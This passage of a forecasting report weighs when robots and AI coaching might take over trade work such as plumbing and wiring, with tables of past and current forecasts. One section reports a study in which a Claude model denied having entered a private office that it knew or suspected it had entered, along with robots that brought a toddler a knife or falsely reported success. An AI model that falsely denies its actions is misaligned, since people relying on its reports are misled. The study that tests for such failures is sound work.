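2. Robots replace the human workers. Using physical technology much like today's, robots and factories could build a complete copy of themselves about once a year.
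3. Very small machines eventually do the building, and their numbers double in days or weeks.

Growth in the second stage compounds. If a robot and its share of the factories, mines and power stations can make another complete set in a year, the number of sets doubles every year. Starting from the about 13,000 humanoids shipped in 2025, annual doubling would produce one for each of the 4.3 million US jobs in the five main trades in a little over eight years. Doubling every six months would take about four years.

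But the argument can't show that robots will learn the trades, because the second stage assumes that they already have. Factories need wiring, pipework and repairs, so a system that copies itself without human labour must include robot electricians. The argument does suggest that once there is one competent robot electrician, it need not take decades to build a million. Until then, a rush to build factories would create more work for human electricians.

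If Davidson and Hadshar's premise is right, the first robot electrician could still arrive sooner, since automated researchers might solve the problems of touch and transfer faster. The time saved would depend on how much of the work is thinking. Suppose that developing a reliable wiring robot would take ten years, with five spent on design and programming, three on physical trials and data collection, and two on getting approvals and arranging supplies. If AI made the design and programming ten times faster and changed nothing else, the project would take five and a half years. Making that work instantaneous would save only another six months.

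Physical trials could take less time, though. Showing 99.9 per cent reliability would take about 3,000 straight successes. At ten minutes a pipe joint, one robot would need three weeks of continuous work to do this, but 100 robots would need only five hours. Better simulators could reduce the number of trials, and AI could choose more informative ones. But more robots would not reveal any sooner whether a joint starts to leak after five winters. Engineers can speed up ageing with heat and pressure, but an insurer may still want evidence from joints that have aged naturally.

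Supply chains also make annual doubling difficult. If the supply of most parts doubled every year but the supply of magnets for motors grew by only 10 per cent, robot production would soon grow by only 10 per cent a year too, unless engineers found a motor that needed fewer magnets. Mines and power lines also need land and permits, and AI has no obvious way to speed up planning hearings tenfold. Anthropic was similarly unsure how much the need for physical testing would slow progress.

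These objections make a one-year doubling time doubtful in the early years. They are weaker against the more modest claim that AI will make robots improve faster than before. The 3 per cent annual fall in robot prices, for instance, happened when people did nearly all the engineering.

### Coaching a person instead

Davidson and Hadshar's first stage needs no robots. A worker could wear a headset or point a phone at a boiler while an AI model identified the parts, suggested a test and explained the next step. The worker would do the physical work, which Astra can't do.

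No published trial has shown how much a current AI model helps novices with plumbing or electrical repairs. The first phase of Project Fetch is a partial substitute, because it compared non-experts with and without AI on unfamiliar equipment. Claude helped most with working out how the equipment functioned and which advice to ignore, and these tasks are also much of the difficulty in repairing an unfamiliar boiler. However, the study had only eight participants, who all used Claude every day, and most of their work was programming.

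In 2011, Steven Henderson and Steven Feiner of Columbia University reported a trial with military mechanics doing real repair tasks inside an armoured vehicle. When a headset drew arrows and labels over the equipment, the mechanics found the right part in about half the time they needed with instructions on a fixed screen. They did not finish the tasks any faster. The headset followed a script and could not diagnose anything, but the result suggests that guidance speeds up finding a part more than working on it.

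Even so, guidance could change who does the work. Suppose that an experienced technician costs $50 an hour and a novice $30:

| | Experienced technician | Novice | Novice with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the fault | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Replacing the part | 50 minutes | 70 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Labour cost | $58 | $65 | $45 |

The experienced technician is cheaper without AI despite the higher wage, but AI makes the novice cheaper even though they are still slower with their hands. Employers would then have less reason to pay extra for years of diagnostic experience. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found a similar levelling in customer support. An AI assistant raised the output of the least experienced staff by about a third and hardly changed that of the most experienced.

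Mistakes could cancel the saving. If the novice's work went wrong on one more visit in ten than the technician's, and each failure cost $200, the average cost would rise to $65. Licensing would also limit the change more in electrical work than in general repair, where householders could use the same guidance to do the work themselves.

AI coaching might also weaken training. In Project Fetch, members of both teams guessed that the team without Claude would do better on a later quiz about the software. An apprentice who always follows instructions from a headset may learn less about why a circuit trips, which would leave the trade with fewer people able to take over when the AI is wrong.

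AI coaching could reach the trades before capable robots do. It requires a phone and a good model, and the person being coached handles the plugs, caps and nuts that Astra failed to handle.

### Good answers in text, mistakes in the room

Both robot control and coaching depend on the model understanding what is in front of it. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when given a text description of a situation, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot in the same situation. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

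In another failure, Claude Fable 5.1 knew or suspected that it had entered a private office but denied it in 62 of 100 simulations. A contractor who relied on a robot's report that it had shut off the power would have a similar problem if the report were false. Astra has also wrongly reported success, though without any sign of concealment. In one RoboDojo task, it concluded that a mug was hanging from a peg because the two overlapped in the camera image, but the mug ended up on the table.

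Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures, so 30 in 100 is not an estimate of how often a household robot would do this. But the gap between text and robot control matters for forecasts, because a model may diagnose a boiler perfectly from a written description and then turn the wrong valve. High scores on written trade exams would therefore be weak evidence that a model could run a repair robot.

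Physical robots provide similar evidence. Zhang and colleagues stopped their real-robot tests of Astra after unsafe movements damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. A year earlier, *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on planning for household robots, but not on fine movement. The best model completed the butter delivery task 40 per cent of the time, while people averaged 95 per cent, according to eWeek's *Glimpse Into the Chaotic Mind of an AI-Powered Vacuum*.

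An AI model's mistakes about its surroundings would delay unsupervised robots more than they would delay coaching by phone, because a person holding the phone can catch mistakes they know enough to recognize. An experienced plumber would notice if the model mistook a gas pipe for a water pipe, but the novice whom the AI was supposed to make employable might not.

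## How past forecasts turned out, why they missed, and what dates are given now

People have been forecasting the automation of manual work for more than sixty years, and many of the dates they gave have passed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. That would include plumbing, but in 1985 there were still no robot plumbers. Simon knew that manual work would be hard for machines, because in a 1960 essay he had listed the flexible use of hands and eyes, and legs that can cross rough ground, among people's greatest remaining advantages.

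### Forecasts with dates

Scoring a forecast requires a date and a clear threshold for success, which could range from a single demonstration to a fall in employment.

Some of the best-defined forecasts come from surveys. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, including wiring a new house, and got about 250 answers per task. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a smaller 2019 survey in which 17 researchers gave the odds of robots folding laundry and 25 gave the odds of robots assembling IKEA furniture.

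Two more sets of forecasts date from early 2018. Rodney Brooks published a list of predictions with dates and promised to review it every year until 2050. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* gives the list and its mid-2026 results. The Midwest Economic Policy Institute and the University of Illinois estimated how many US building workers automation could displace by 2057, according to ENR's *Trainers Sharpen Worker Skills for Automation*.

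| Forecast | Claim | What counts | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any human work by 1985 | Ability | Missed |
| Moravec, 1991 | General-purpose robots clean bathrooms, tune cars and do stonework between 2000 and 2010 | Robots in use | Missed |
| Moravec, 1991 | General-purpose robots learn from experience by 2020 | Robots in use | Missed, though laboratories had robots that learned |
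| Levy and Murnane, 2004 | Driving in traffic will resist automation (no date) | Ability | Wrong |
| Midwest study, 2018 | Automation displaces or replaces 2.7 million US building workers by 2057 | Employment | Not yet due |
| Brooks, 2018 | Dexterous robot hands are generally available by 2040, but not before 2030 | Products on sale | Not yet due |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Robots in use | Missed |
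| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 survey | Folding laundry: 50% chance by 2024, 80% by 2029 | Ability | Robots fold laundry, but more slowly than people |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 survey | Assembling IKEA furniture: 50% chance by 2024, 90% by 2029 | Ability | A robot has assembled a side table, with magnets instead of screws |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Wiring a new house: 50% chance by 2040 | Ability | Not yet due |
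| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Solving a famous open problem in mathematics: 50% chance by 2050 | Ability | AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |
| Elon Musk, January 2025 | Several thousand Optimus humanoids do useful work by the end of 2025 | Robots in use | Missed |

The survey percentages for 2019 are medians of widely differing answers. The researchers' answers about laundry within five years ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

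Laundry also shows how much the wording matters. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". Robots have folded hundreds of thousands of towels for paying customers, but Epoch AI found that they typically take three to ten times as long as people. Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year if it chose to. Such a forecast is hard to prove wrong, because its defenders can reply that nobody tried. That reply is weak for laundry, since several well-funded companies are working on it, but it would be stronger for house wiring.

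The 2023 survey also tests the order that Moravec's paradox predicts, and the researchers got it wrong. They expected AI to wire a house in 17 years, to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 22, and to solve a problem as hard as the Riemann hypothesis in 27. The mathematics came first, about 24 years ahead of their date. The survey asked for a solution without further human help, which is stricter than a proof made with AI, but that can hardly explain so large an error. When asked which occupation would be among the last to be automated, the researchers most often named one in computing or mathematics, and construction was not among their five most common answers.

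Two years later, the experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Few forecasters can have expected this to happen the following year, though a 60 per cent forecast isn't wrong when the event happens.

### From the desert race to the robotaxi

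Driving has the fullest record of forecasts of any physical skill that machines have learned, and some of those forecasts underestimated the machines while others overestimated them. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of work that computers would struggle to take over. A driver making the turn watches other cars, pedestrians and signals, and Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone writing down the rules for it.

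In March of the same year, the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle covered about 7 miles of the 142-mile course. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. The desert had no oncoming traffic, so this result did not refute Levy and Murnane. DARPA's 2007 race, held in a mock town with moving cars, came much closer to refuting them.

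| Year | Event | Years from the 2005 race |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Ernst Dickmanns of Munich shows a car driving itself on a freeway | 18 before |
| 2005 | Five vehicles finish the desert race | 0 |
| 2007 | Vehicles handle traffic in a mock town | 2 after |
| 2020 | Waymo opens a taxi service with nobody at the wheel to the public near Phoenix | 15 after |
| 2025 | Waymo serves five major US cities | 20 after |

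The lag between demonstration and paid service was therefore 15 years counting from the desert race, or 33 counting from Munich. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls attending a talk about the Munich car in 1987 and riding in a forerunner of Waymo's cars on a California highway in 2012. By August 2026, Waymo had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco.

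Growth since then has been faster than might be expected after such a long wait. Waymo planned to go from five cities to ten in 2026, and Brooks expected it to succeed. If the number of cities kept doubling every year, it would pass 50 during 2029. Brooks had predicted in 2018 that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. But in May 2026 Waymo stopped its cars from using freeways after several safety incidents.

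Counting the cities with autonomous vehicles can exaggerate progress, since a city counts even if the cars cover only a small part of it. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* discusses a better measure, the percentage of US ride-hailing trips that autonomous vehicles will provide.

The cars also still depend on people. Remote staff answer cars' requests for guidance, and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers have left open. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes a power cut that darkened much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but some first sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe. The requests came faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

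The cost of using robots in the trades depends heavily on how many machines one person can supervise. One supervisor might manage 20 wiring robots that get stuck at random times, but not 20 that all get stuck at once because a manufacturer has changed its junction box.

If the trades followed the same course as driving, and a robot first wired a whole new house unaided in 2030, customers in a few places could hire one in 2045. But that 15-year gap comes from driving alone, and the trades differ from driving. The wait could be shorter because a contractor could use a robot for one task and leave the rest to people, whereas a taxi has to be safe on every street it serves before the driver can leave. It could also be longer, because nobody can map the inside of a wall in advance the way Waymo can map its streets.

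Levy and Murnane were wrong about the technology, but anyone who followed their career advice did not suffer for it. The United States still employs about two million heavy-truck drivers, more than 20 years after the desert race.

### Five explanations for the misses

Forecasters' errors have several common explanations. Each fits some of the cases and fails on others.

**Demonstrations and reliable work.** Driving fits this explanation well, since anyone who saw only the film of the 1987 car would have thought the problem was solved. Parcel delivery fits too, because in 2019 a carmaker and a humanoid robot company filmed a robot getting out of a van and leaving a package on a doorstep. Brooks had predicted the year before that robots would not deliver parcels from van to front door before 2028, and in mid-2026 he saw no plausible demonstration of the whole task. In *Getting Robots Deployed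 at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient* (2025), Brooks nevertheless calls this a golden age for deploying robots, because phones, scooters and household appliances have made cameras, motors and processors cheap. The explanation fails for Simon, who had no impressive robot to mislead him. He relied on programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles, and expected physical skill to follow.

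**Feasibility and profit.** Explore the Trades' *Are Trade Jobs Safe From AI?* describes how Walmart put shelf-checking robots in about 500 of its 4,700 US stores. The robots could do the job, but Walmart scrapped them after finding that its workers did at least as well. Cost also explains much of the disappointment with Japan's early construction robots. It doesn't explain why Moravec's date for bathroom-cleaning robots was wrong, because in 2010 no general-purpose robot could clean a bathroom at any price.

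**Controlled settings and real sites.** Brooks complains that the "homes" in videos of humanoid robots are film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody living in them. He has experience with real homes, having co-founded a company that has sold 55 million cleaning robots. Zak Podkaminer of Construction Robotics, which makes a bricklaying machine, told ENR that construction jobs generally have too many variables for robots. The difference between controlled settings and real sites is the best of the five explanations for why so few robots do repair work. It explains less of the delay in self-driving cars, because Google's cars were already on public highways by 2012 and still needed eight more years.

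**Tasks and jobs.** The Midwest study is the clearest case of a forecast that appears to count automated tasks as lost jobs. It started from an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that robots could do 49 per cent of construction tasks on average, including half of the tasks done by carpenters and plumbers and 42 per cent of those done by electricians. Construction Dive reports that the study counted 435,000 carpenters among the workers whom machines could replace. That is half of the roughly 870,000 carpenters in the country, so the study seems to have multiplied the share of tasks by the number of jobs. This method assumes that a machine able to do half of each carpenter's work would replace half the carpenters, and it leaves out any growth in demand.

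The claim grew stronger as it spread. The study's page, *The Potential Economic Consequences of a Highly Automated Construction Industry*, calls the study a "theoretical assessment". Construction Dive wrote that about 49 per cent of construction jobs could be automated. DWM's *Construction Automation Could Kill Millions of Jobs* (2018) reassured readers in the door and window trade that carpenters who install their products "might be safe – for a while".

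The study's ranking of the trades has held up better than its arithmetic. It put painters at 90 per cent and heavy equipment operators at 88 per cent, and robots have since made some of their greatest progress in those two jobs. It is too early to judge the 2057 figure. If automation had advanced at a steady rate since 2018, machines would now be doing about 11 per cent of the carpentry tasks that people did then. On-site robots do far less than that, but new technology rarely spreads at a steady rate.

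Frey and Osborne's probabilities made it easy to confuse tasks with jobs in the same way, and AI researchers seem to confuse them too. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The researchers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues could not explain the 69-year gap, but they suggested that people may not think of physical work unless asked about occupations.

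**Incentives.** In 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In January 2025 he expected several thousand Optimus robots to be doing useful work by the end of that year, and a year later he acknowledged that Tesla was not yet using them in its factories in any material way. An early date attracts investors and staff, and missing it has done Tesla little harm. But Simon and Moravec were also decades too early, and they were academics with no product to sell. Interests can also push forecasts the other way. Explore the Trades recruits apprentices and calls trade careers "AI-proof". Brooks runs a company whose warehouse robots aren't humanoids, and he has a reputation as a sceptic to protect.

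This list omits an explanation that fits Simon as well as Levy and Murnane. They assumed that what was true of the machines they knew would be true of later ones. Simon expected methods that worked for theorems to work for manual tasks. Levy and Murnane expected programmers to go on writing rules, but learned models made many of those rules unnecessary. These errors went in opposite directions, so a forecaster can't correct for them by adding or subtracting a few years.

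Brooks thinks many people go wrong by confusing the speeds of different processes. New research ideas take 10 to 20 years to become solid laboratory demonstrations. Software then typically takes another 20 years or more to spread widely, hardware takes longer, and reshaping an economy takes more than 50 years. During a gold rush, improvements arrive every six months, and people assume everything else will move as quickly.

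When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always believe their own time is different. That reply dismisses the question too quickly, because his list of slow technologies is only a selection and there are exceptions. Chatbots reached hundreds of millions of users within three years. Brooks also admits he did not foresee that SpaceX would go from 46 launches of its Falcon 9 rocket to 582 in eight years, growth of about 38 per cent a year in very demanding hardware.

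### Are the famous misses typical?

People retell bold forecasts that fail and usually forget cautious ones that succeed. Few remember Moravec for being roughly right about when computing power would become cheap. In 1981, a friend told Roger Wakefield that robots would never do plumbing. The friend has been right for 45 years so far, but the forecast is known only because Wakefield told a reporter about it.

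The record of past forecasts is also biased because, until an event happens, only forecasts that were too early can fail. If three people predict that a competent robot plumber will arrive in 2020, 2035 and 2060 respectively, and it arrives in 2040, only the first forecast has failed by 2026. In 2040, the forecasts prove to be 20 years too early, 5 years too early and 20 years too late, so they were fairly balanced. Robot plumbers don't exist yet, so every forecast of them that has come due was too early. This would be true even if forecasters as a group had no tendency to predict too early.

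Forecasts of events that have already happened are a fairer test, and some of these were too optimistic while others were too pessimistic. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost 40. Levy and Murnane were too pessimistic about driving, and Musk was too optimistic. Researchers were far too pessimistic about mathematics.

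Another check is to choose the questions in advance and keep asking them. Grace and colleagues repeated 32 questions from their 2022 survey a year later. The expected date moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. ChatGPT had come out between the surveys. Among respondents who named a year for each probability, the typical date for writing a bestselling novel moved about six years earlier, while those for folding laundry and building LEGO sets changed by less than a year. Respondents treated ChatGPT as evidence about language tasks but not manual ones, which was reasonable in 2023. Astra's success at controlling robots three years later suggests that the two are more closely connected than they thought.

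Even on fixed questions, the format changes the answer. Half of the researchers gave the year by which they thought an event had a certain probability, and half gave the probability that it would happen by a certain year. For machines that could do every task, the date with a 50% chance was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. Grace and colleagues averaged the two because they did not know which was more accurate. The change of wording doubled the wait, which is a reason to be wary of any survey date that looks precise, including 2040 for house wiring.

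### The dates on offer now

Current forecasts range from 2029 to after 2060, but they are about different things.

| Forecaster | Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2025 | May 2029 (median) | US consumers can buy a Tesla humanoid |
| Junior AI professionals surveyed before 2025, from Epoch AI | Half say by 2030, 90% by 2040 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people |
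| Brooks, 2018 and 2025 | 2030 to 2040 | Dexterous robot hands are generally available, though still far worse than human ones beyond 2036 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 2040 | A leading laboratory could build a robot that wires a new house |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | 2050 (median) | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Bank of America, 2026 | 2060 | The world has 3 billion humanoids |

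The expert panel's date is the easiest to misread because its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) covers only non-physical work. AGI could arrive under that definition even if no robot could change a tap. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the experts gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, their median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047.

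The panel may also have underestimated how quickly AI will automate office work. In the same survey, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. By 8 May a new model had reached 3.1 hours. If AI speeds up robotics research, an error in the date for office work would carry over into the date for the trades.

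On the forecasting platform Metaculus (2024), 161 people had forecast when Tesla's humanoids would be available to US consumers. Their central range ran from July 2027 to June 2033. They gave an 18 per cent chance that Tesla would be able to mass-produce humanoids by the end of 2027. On a separate question, forecasters gave a 42 per cent chance that a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks from video would be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. A robot could meet the conditions of all three questions without being useful for plumbing. In July 2026 Metaculus forecasters also expected four or five robotics companies to be worth more than $100 billion before 2032, but such valuations measure investors' hopes.

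Robot companies and their backers also tend to count machines sold. Buntz (2025), in *The $15 billion bet*, quotes a prediction that many homes will have a humanoid, "but probably not until 2030". Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America forecasts 3 billion humanoids by 2060 but acknowledges technical, regulatory and economic hurdles. To reach that total from the roughly 13,000 shipped in 2025, sales would have to grow by about 37 per cent a year for 35 years, even if no robot wore out. Falcon 9 launches grew about as fast, but for less than a quarter as long.

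Brooks's forecasts are the most relevant to the physical skill that the trades need. Besides dexterous hands, his 2018 list includes a robot that can find its way around nearly any US home, with its steps and clutter. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. In mid-2026 he thought the product dates might be too early, because nobody had demonstrated the ability. Figure's tests in unfamiliar homes are at least a partial demonstration, although doing three chores doesn't show that a robot can cope with nearly any US home.

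Brooks's record is good, but the scoring favours him. A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" 2028 counts as correct if it happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. He also judges his own results, and some depend on definitions. For example, he predicted that no driverless taxi would pick up and drop off passengers at arbitrary places in a major US city before 2032. Waymo's app already offers something very similar. Brooks can point out that remote staff help the cars, and that in August 2026 a Waymo car failed to take him home despite 20 minutes with customer support. Many other Waymo passengers would probably say his prediction had failed.

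Forecasters at the other extreme expect very fast progress in AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group whose members mostly said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, apparently including physical tasks.

Several of these dates could be right together. Tesla could sell humanoids in 2029 that fetch drinks and fold towels, a laboratory could wire a show house in 2035, and robot hands could still be much worse than human ones in 2036. There could be more electricians than today throughout that period. Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers* is one of the few questions about employment itself, but it doesn't cover people who do repairs.

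Brooks and the fast-progress group contradict each other. A machine that did every task better than people by 2030 would need dexterous hands, and Brooks expects robot hands to remain pathetic until at least 2036. They disagree about whether more capable AI can make up for poor touch and fragile fingers, and about how much of the 15 years it took to automate driving was unavoidable. If a plumber still fits pipe better or more cheaply than any machine at the end of 2030, half of the fast-progress group will have missed their date.

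## Signals that manual skill is becoming tractable

Forecasters whose timelines differ by decades can still agree in advance on which results would change their minds. The most useful are those that robots are unlikely to achieve unless they are close to doing trade work. The table lists nine signals, roughly in the order they should appear.

| Signal | Threshold | Nearest reading, December 2026 | Delay before jobs change |
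|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone, compared with the same robot under remote control | 90% of a skilled operator's success and half the speed, on pipe and wiring | Equal success at folding shirts; a seventh of the speed at moving items between bins | 10–20 years |
| Demonstrations needed per new task | One gives 90% success on an unfamiliar fitting | One gives 59% on short, simple tasks | 10–20 years |
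| Unedited success in unfamiliar buildings | 90% of whole repairs in 100 occupied homes | 56% of whole chores in 30 homes | 8–15 years |
| Tool use on worn parts | 90% of 100 assorted old fittings, with no more breakages than a plumber | 90% with one lockbox key | 5–15 years |
| Work done between human interventions | A tradesperson's full day of output, in varied buildings | 4 minutes at moving items; 24 hours at folding napkins | 5–10 years |
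| Repeat purchases by trade subcontractors | Half of small buyers buy or lease again, without subsidy | 16% of surveyed contractors use site robots regularly | 3–8 years |
| Prices per finished job | Several firms undercut local plumbers for two years, at a profit | Humanoid makers charge by the machine or the month | 2–5 years |
| Insurance, inspection and warranties | The same terms as for human work | No claims record for robot plumbers | 1–5 years |
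| Hours per job, apprentice intake and relative wages | Hours fall 10% in five years on the same kind of job | No clear fall in US housebuilding since 1969 | None |

The thresholds and delays are rough judgements. Each delay runs from when robots meet the threshold to a noticeable fall in the labour a trade needs, and the longest allow for a lag like the 15 years in driving. More capable AI could shorten the early delays most, because they include the most engineering. The order could also vary, since a company that sells finished repairs, for example, may never sell a robot to a subcontractor.

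### The same robot with and without an operator

Laboratories will probably close the performance gap between a robot acting alone and the same robot under an operator's control before they close other gaps, because they can work on it at a workbench, without customers.

With shirts, the model that Ai and colleagues tested succeeded as often as experienced operators did, but models can still be much slower than people. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) timed a robot arm moving wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. People operating the arm remotely took an average of 10.5 seconds per item, and the two best models took about 77 seconds, counting each unrecoverable failure as 240 seconds. Arkhangelskiy also mentions a human pace of 2.7 seconds, presumably for people using their own hands. If so, the arm and its controls made people about four times slower, and replacing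 the operator with a model made the arm another seven times slower. These were openly available models with standard training settings, so better-tuned ones would probably be faster.

The gap between the operator and the model can also close because the operator does badly, as may have happened when operators folded shirts with unfamiliar robot arms. So for the trades, the comparison is informative only if the operator nearly always completes the job. The operator and the model also need the same set-up, because rearranging the camera and bins changed one model's completion rate by 22 percentage points.

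### Demonstrations for each new task

The number of demonstrations a robot needs to learn a task matters most in repair work, where many fittings are one-offs. The best recent figure comes from Generalist AI's GEN-1.5, which had a 59 per cent success rate after one demonstration, though only on short tasks.

The same model can adapt what it has learned to a different tool. The Chinese report *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, from 极客公园, describes a robot that researchers taught to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When they replaced the brush with a banana, the robot laid it flat against the table and swept with it. When they gave it a dustpan, it used its other hand to push the blocks onto the pan and tipped them into the bowl. A plumber without the right wrench needs a similar ability, although blocks are light and easy to move.

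In *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, the roboticist Chris Paxton (2026) explains that a demonstration shows every movement, while an instruction such as "put away the groceries" leaves out where the milk goes and which way the labels face. Spoken coaching can still work. Ai and colleagues' robot only partly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer when told to, but did much better when a person talked it through each step. After several coaching sessions, the researchers trained the part of the system that chooses the next step, and the robot could then do the task without a coach.

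The number of demonstrations recorded for a task can understate the training behind it, because the model may have already learned from related data. Ai and colleagues had recorded no demonstrations of the air fryer task, but a search of their training data found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related footage from another collection. Generalist AI likewise compares a short demonstration to reminding the model of something it can almost do already. By contrast, none of the four models in Arkhangelskiy's test could do the bin task without extra training, which took 449 demonstrations lasting about 13 hours. A fair test for the trades would use a type of fitting that the developer could show was absent from the training data.

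### Buildings the robot has never seen

Figure's test in 30 unfamiliar homes comes closest to the right kind of evidence. In a blind evaluation, the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). With that many trials, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, or somewhat more because trials in the same home resemble one another. Most robot studies have far wider margins.

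Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), posted four hours of footage from the homes. That is far more than the usual short clip, but it is probably still a selection, because the 237 successes alone would fill nearly six hours if they took 90 seconds each on average. The footage also includes details that the success rate doesn't capture. Folding four towels took more than five minutes, and a person handed the robot the basket for the toys, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

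极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry said Figure's model doesn't really generalise. An outside evaluator could help settle the dispute by choosing the homes and the chores. Figure also placed the objects before each trial, according to 华尔街见闻. A plumbing test would instead use a fault already present in the building.

Openly available models are further behind. *HEIR* (2026) tested several in ordinary household scenes, and without extra training they failed so badly that the researchers didn't score them. After training on data from such scenes, three models succeeded in 37, 60 and 68 per cent of attempts at picking things up and putting them down. Holson told Scientific American that each step towards generalisation seems to take about ten times as much data.

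The 90 per cent threshold has a precedent in housework. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot that did laundry and cleaning with more than 90 per cent reliability could open a large consumer market even at a price of about $20,000. For plumbing, how the robot fails matters more. A robot that shuts off the water and calls for help is far more useful than one that leaves a joint dripping inside a wall, so a test should count the two kinds of failure separately.

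### Force on worn and non-standard parts

Ryu and colleagues list four things that make handling difficult: tight tolerances, success that depends on force rather than position, contact that alternates between gripping and slipping, and details the camera can't see. A corroded valve under a sink can combine all four. Success with such parts would be strong evidence against Brooks's scepticism about training on video.

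Physical Intelligence's robots have made more progress without force sensors than Holson expected. He told Scientific American that cameras on the robots' wrists show their rubber fingers bending, and the model can infer force from that. When a robot spreads peanut butter, the cameras can also show the knife bending and the bread flattening.

This method works less well on metal. A seized brass nut may hardly move before it turns or breaks, and the sink may block the operator's view. New parts are also a poor substitute for old ones, because what a robot learns about how a model of valve usually behaves may not hold after 40 years of limescale.

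A better test would be cheap to run. A laboratory could collect 100 valves and joints from demolished buildings, mount them in cramped cabinets, and have a robot undo and replace each one. A plumber would do the same with a matching set. The evaluator would count the parts replaced, the parts the robot correctly gave up on, and the parts it broke. Even if the robot broke none, the evaluator could be 95 per cent confident only that its true breakage rate was below about 3 per cent.

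### Work between interventions

*Habilis-β* (2026) describes a simple way to measure how often a robot needs help. The robot repeats a task continuously, typically for an hour, and evaluators record an intervention whenever it runs out of time or an operator has to stop it.

How long a robot can work without help depends heavily on the task. Dyna Robotics's machine folded napkins for 24 hours unaided, but the best open model in Arkhangelskiy's benchmark needed a person about every 4 minutes, according to *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), a presentation of the benchmark. Companies also report different measures. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a robot running a Physical Intelligence model at a commercial laundry worked autonomously 92 per cent of the time. The other 8 per cent is nearly 5 minutes an hour, which could be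 one long intervention or 29 corrections of 10 seconds each. One person could supervise many robots in the first case, but would constantly switch between them in the second.

Counting only a robot's failures can hide the routine work people still do to keep it running. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot that could solder without continuous attention, but an operator still had to load and remove material every 12 to 15 minutes. Remote help is also easy to overlook. A warehouse customer quoted by Physical Intelligence still has a "remote intervention team", though it says better models have reduced the team's fatigue.

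Counting the hours between requests for help is misleading when the robot is slow. If it works at a tenth of human speed and needs help once every eight hours, it needs help once for every 48 minutes of human work. The threshold in the table therefore uses output instead of time. It also requires varied buildings, because a robot that can work all day in a laundry may still get stuck in a basement. A basement may lack the internet connection that most of Physical Intelligence's partners rely on to run their models, and some partners have already had network problems.

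### What customers and insurers do

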